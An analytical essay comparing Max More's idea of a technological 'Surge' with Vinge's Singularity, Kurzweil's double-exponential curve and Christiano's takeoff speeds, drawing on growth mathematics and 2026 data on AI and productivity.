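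Finney's warning points to a gap in More's case, because obstacles that slow change don't necessarily make it smooth. Gwern, in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, argues that existing companies are so built around human workers that they can't use new automation well until someone rethinks the whole business. Meanwhile the unused possibilities build up, and a crisis can release them abruptly. More came close to saying this in 2002. He expected human psychology to hold back progress until technology could alter it, shortly before the Singularity, and thought that Kurzweil's models might therefore show too much progress early on and too little near the end. *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him as expecting technologies to take off at different speeds, in "maybe a series of surges". Such a future could include very sudden changes, even if no single one transformed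 everything.

### AI in the economy of 2026

According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that each advance in AI will have to wait until the previous one is widely deployed, and that safety concerns, regulation and inertia make deployment slow. They therefore expect slow deployment to slow AI progress itself, whereas More's second doubt allows superintelligence to arrive suddenly and concerns only how quickly its effects follow. But AI companies can use new models in their own research first, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed suggests that at least one of them hasn't had to wait for the rest of the economy.

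So far the wider economy looks much as More would expect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and ordinary by historical standards. In 2025 a reader of More's newsletter pointed out that American productivity rose 110% from 1950 to 1985 but only 79% from 1985 to 2020, or about 2.1% and 1.7% a year. A reply, apparently by More, conceded that there was no trend towards faster economic growth and "no sign" yet that AI would change this. In an article about a Goldman Sachs analyst's comparison of AI with the computer revolution, Fortune (2026) described workers' adoption of AI as grudging and often optional.

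MIT Sloan (2026), in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. A 180% rise in coding would produce a 30% rise in releases if writing code makes up about 36% of the work behind a release and the rest goes no faster than before. If releases lag this far behind coding even though software needs no factories, More's point about organisations doesn't depend on his point about physical construction.

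AI use and investment have grown much faster than productivity. More than a billion people now use AI. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the chipmaker's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) attributes part of an upward revision in growth to business investment in AI. This looks like the pull on other industries that More described. It also shows that companies can raise money and start building very quickly when they expect a large enough return, which weakens his assumption that a superintelligence would have trouble finding partners.

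These delays only partly test More's premise, because today's AI is not superintelligent. People still have to decide where to use it, check its work and reorganise their companies around it. Vinge's prediction was about what would happen once machines no longer needed that help. A superintelligence might plan the reorganisation itself, or start a competing company that had nothing to reorganise. Slow productivity growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with a later Singularity.

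Delays that aren't caused by weaknesses in the AI are better evidence for More. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026 the first patient received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. The company says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. A superintelligence might find a better drug in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for results from patients unless regulators accepted a simulation instead of a trial.

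## How a Surge differs from a Singularity, an exponential curve and a soft takeoff

Suppose AI designs a drug in an afternoon and doctors start prescribing it four years later. Max More could call that part of a Surge, Kurzweil could call it exponential growth, and Vinge could call it an early stage of a soft takeoff. "Surge" is a distinct forecast only if some possible future would fit it but not the other terms, or the reverse. Whether such a future exists depends on the definition of "Surge", which More has changed several times.

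### How the definition changed

In 1998 More defined the Surge by contrasting it with the Singularity. In a Surge, progress would speed up greatly, but the curve would come nowhere near vertical. But in his 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil, More listed the Surge as one of three kinds of Singularity.

- The prediction horizon is a time beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Some people put it at a fixed date, such as 2035. More thought it could also move, since people will see further as they get closer.
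- The AI-Singularity, which More associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, begins when superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI. The machines leave humans behind, unless they choose to raise people to their own level.
- The Surge is a rapid but not discontinuous change from the human condition to a "posthuman" one, without ageing and with superintelligence. People may go through it in stages and at different times. More thought very long lives would probably come before superintelligence.

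More gave two reasons for calling the Surge a Singularity. It would be very short by historical standards, "an unprecedented break from the past," and life afterwards would be largely or completely incomprehensible to people today. Here he conceded a lot to Vinge. In 1998 More had denied there would be a break and had confidently described how superintelligences would do business.

The 2002 version is also very close to Kurzweil's view. Yudkowsky later divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools, which LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* lists as accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). The event horizon corresponds to More's prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion to his AI-Singularity, which leaves accelerating change as the match for the Surge.

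More and Kurzweil even gave similar dates. More expected the posthuman Singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse as convincingly as a person, and that the Singularity would come in about 2045. He pointed out that he and More might be only five years apart. More has since become more cautious about the short term. He doubts that large language models, the current type of AI, will lead to superintelligence, according to Prisco, who talked to him in 2026.

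In 2006 More again expressed doubt about the Singularity, telling Freyermuth in *The Future Hasn't Started Yet* that he was "a little bit of a Singularity skeptic" and didn't expect "a single point of maximum acceleration". He still expected change to accelerate and superintelligence to arrive.

*Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009) completely separates the terms "Surge" and "Singularity". Max More thought Kurzweil's success had reduced discussion of the future to arguments for and against the Singularity, and he wanted to widen it. He proposed five levels of change. At level 1, civilisation gives up technology, and at level 2, technology stays as it is. At level 3, it advances in a straight line, as most people and most television science fiction assume. At level 4, the Surge, progress is exponential but constrained, and may slow down before it surges again. At level 5, the Singularity,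 progress is faster than exponential.

Each level has a voluntary and an authoritarian form, which makes ten scenarios. An "Emergent Surge" results from many separate decisions, while in a "Forced Surge" a central plan pushes technology forward. More stressed that he meant the scenarios to help people prepare, not to predict the future.

The line between levels 4 and 5 is hard to apply. The world economy already grows exponentially, at about 3% a year, so level 4 could describe the present. If growth rises to 6% and then to 12%, it is faster than exponential, which is how More describes level 5. A Surge fits between the two only if growth speeds up for a while and then slows.

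More later described a Surge, in a quote from *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity*, as a rapid increase in a technology's growth rate that "gradually tails off or it flattens off". This is his clearest description of the curve, and it differs from his 1998 account, which didn't mention progress slowing down again.

More's latest version, in the August 2025 essay "The Non-Singular Singularity", treats a Surge as something people might try to bring about, not just expect. A reader's comment quotes More asking whether people can "maintain AC but avoid IE and a PH". The initials apparently stand for accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. Accelerating change without the other two is roughly a Surge.

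In another comment, the writer, apparently More, says many enthusiasts see the "singularity as phase change rather than as an exponential". More himself had called the Surge a "phase change" in 2002. In the essay's opening lines, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he promises a later part with alternative models of AI-driven progress. Those models might settle the definition, but Reletter's list of *Extropic Thoughts* issues, which runs to early 2026, doesn't include that part.

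### When growth reaches infinity

The 2002 dialogue also includes mathematics that Kurzweil worked out with Moravec by email in 1999. It shows that a small change in assumptions turns an exponential curve into one that becomes infinite.

Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the power of those computers. Researchers use computers to gain knowledge, so assume that W grows at a rate equal to V, ignoring constants. How W grows over time then depends on how much computing power a given amount of knowledge provides.

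This is Sandberg's growth equation with W in place of X. If V = W, knowledge grows exponentially. If V = W², it reaches a finite-time singularity, becoming infinite after one unit of time when it starts from W = 1.

Squaring is a strong assumption, but a much weaker one has the same result. If V = W^1.1, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the one before. The solution is W = 1/(1 − 0.1t)^10, which becomes infinite at t = 10:

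| Time | W if V = W | W if V = W^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 9.31 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 22,026 | infinite |

For a technology that starts out doubling every two years, one unit of time is about 2.9 years. After almost three years the two curves differ by about 5%, which measurement error could easily hide. After 14 years they differ by a factor of seven, and after 29 years one of them is infinite. A few years of data on AI progress therefore can't show which curve the world is following.

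Moravec had a good argument for the steeper kind of curve. Kurzweil had assumed that each innovation adds a fixed amount of computing power, but Moravec pointed out that the gains from independent innovations multiply. One might halve the computation a task requires, another might get twice the computation from the same number of circuits, and a third might fit twice as many circuits into the same space. Together they would make the computer eight times as powerful. Ten such innovations would make it 1,024 times as powerful, but only 11 times if each added just the power of the original machine. On Moravec's assumption, V grows exponentially with W, and both become infinite even sooner than with V = W².

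Moravec then weakened his own argument by noting that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and that searching a growing body of knowledge takes more computation. He and Kurzweil agreed that the truth lay somewhere between their assumptions. But Kurzweil noticed that even his assumption could lead to infinity. If spending on computers and the power of those computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge.

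Chips, energy and raw materials are limited, so real growth has to slow down before the date when the formula reaches infinity. Kurzweil himself assumed that the formulas would stop applying just before then.

In More's 2012 definition, a Singularity differs from a Surge because its curve goes vertical and reaches "an infinite rate of change in a finite amount of time". Nothing physical can change infinitely fast, so by that test every possible future is a Surge. Vinge had already said in 1998 that his Singularity didn't require infinity, so the test doesn't separate More's view from his. The important question is how much, and how quickly, the world changes before growth slows.

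### Kurzweil's curve as both Surge and Singularity

Kurzweil believed that computing power was growing as a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. By his figures, computing power took three years to double in the early 1900s, two years by mid-century and only one year by 2002. He attributed this to computers improving while spending on them was also growing exponentially.

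His equations do produce a double exponential, but he solved them incorrectly. Ignoring constants, the solution he printed has the form (a^t)^t, which simplifies to a^(t²). Its growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. The mistake matters little, because the separate formula he fitted to historical data is a true double exponential.

That formula makes the Singularity look surprisingly gradual. By my reckoning, it never bends sharply enough to count as a break, since the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles about every 14 months in 2000 and about every eight months in 2045. Over those 45 years it rises about a million billion times.

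 The change would be enormous, but the curve is smooth throughout.

Kurzweil recognised this in 2002, when he called his double exponential an analysis of "the Singularity as a 'surge' phenomenon" and described it as the conservative view. More didn't object to this use of his term. He found the analysis of trends compelling but questioned how soon the new technologies would have their full effects. In 2009, however, More put "double-exponential progress" at level 5, with the Singularity, although Kurzweil's curve hadn't changed.

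An ordinary exponential curve cannot define a Surge either. It grows by the same percentage every year, so it has no "knee of the curve", the point where Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth turns from slow to explosive. The apparent bend moves when someone rescales the graph. A Surge must involve a rise in the growth rate, or nothing would distinguish it from the decades before.

### Soft takeoff and slow takeoff

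Vinge would probably have called More's Surge a Singularity with a soft takeoff. His 1998 ranking of scenarios included a gentle takeoff, so he counted a gradual transition as a Singularity. More took much the same view in 2002, when he classified the Surge as a kind of Singularity.

The two ideas still differ because a takeoff concerns changes in AI itself, whereas a Surge, at least in 1998, was about changes in the rest of the world. AI in a laboratory could go through a hard takeoff in a week while the economy outside took ten years to change.

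The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a more precise definition in *Takeoff speeds* (2018): in a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the present rate of about 3%, doubling takes about 23 years.

Like More's in 1998, Christiano's definition is based on effects, but it also includes numbers. "Slow" is a misleading word for it, because output could double in four years and again in the fifth, and the world could be unrecognisable by then. More's Surge could also be much gentler than that. If growth rose to 8% a year for several decades and then fell back, it would fit his description, but output would never double in a year, so Christiano's test would never apply.

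### Three test cases

Three imaginary futures show how far the definitions disagree:

| Future | More in 1998 | More in 2002 | More in 2009 | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives suddenly, but its effects spread gradually over ten years | Surge | Surge | Singularity | Slow takeoff |
| Change follows a smooth curve but transforms the world in two years | Unclear | Surge | Singularity | Fast takeoff |
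| The world changes suddenly, then progress levels off | Not a Surge | Not a Surge | Unclear | Fast takeoff |

The most important case is sudden superintelligence with gradual effects, because More's 1998 argument explicitly allowed for it. In 2009 he wrote that Singularity scenarios arise from "the discontinuous arrival of superintelligence", whatever its effects. The later definition therefore drops the most distinctive part of the earlier one.

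If world growth climbs steadily from 3% to 100% a year over those ten years, output more than doubles in the first four. This happens long before output first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

If the same climb takes only two years, output doubles in the second year without an earlier four-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast even though the curve is smooth. It is still a Surge by More's 2002 definition, because the change is historically brief but not discontinuous. But it seems to contradict his 1998 claim that the old rules would not disappear "even within years". People could still lose their careers and way of life in those two years, and the smoothness of the curve would be little comfort to them.

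A sudden jump followed by a plateau isn't continuous, so it fails the 1998 test, but it does flatten off, as More said in 2012 that a Surge would. Hanson argued that a one-time fall in costs raises output only once. Such a fall could produce a curve like this if companies adopted the improvement behind it very quickly.

The 1998 version is the most useful of these because it makes a falsifiable claim, that the world will change gradually however superintelligence arrives. Neither Kurzweil's curve nor a soft takeoff implies this. The claim still needs a timescale. Christiano's four-year doubling would be a reasonable one, although More never adopted it.

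### Passive hope

In 2002 More also preferred a Surge because he worried that the idea of a Singularity attracts people who want salvation, especially if they believe that it will come on a particular date and that other people's work makes it inevitable. He called them "Passive Singularitarians". He already saw advocates of very long life who apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. He thought Vinge's phrase about the old rules going in the blink of an eye came "dangerously close to encouraging a belief in a Future Rapture".

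Kurzweil agreed that passivity was a mistake, since technology could also go badly wrong. But he didn't think the longing for salvation was necessarily irrational. He suggested that people might have it "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", in which case religion had hijacked the Singularity and not the other way round. More asked who could have given people such a longing for that purpose, since nobody designed them. He thought the longing might be a side effect of the desire to understand and solve problems. Kurzweil replied that it had evolved and was useful to a species able to extend its own abilities.

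Kurzweil's reply doesn't really answer the question. Evolution favours traits that helped past generations survive, so it can't have prepared people for an event in 2045. But More's worry isn't evidence against the Singularity either, because a forecast can attract wishful thinkers and still be right. A Surge could attract them too, since anyone who expects ageing to end by the middle of the century has the same excuse not to exercise, whether they expect a Surge or a Singularity.

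The expected date affects what it makes sense to do now. More gave the example of saving. Someone who expects another 50 years of ordinary human life should save and let the returns compound, while someone who expects a vertical ascent much sooner might spend almost everything. If the ascent turns out to be a Surge that takes decades, the spender will have to live through it with little saved.
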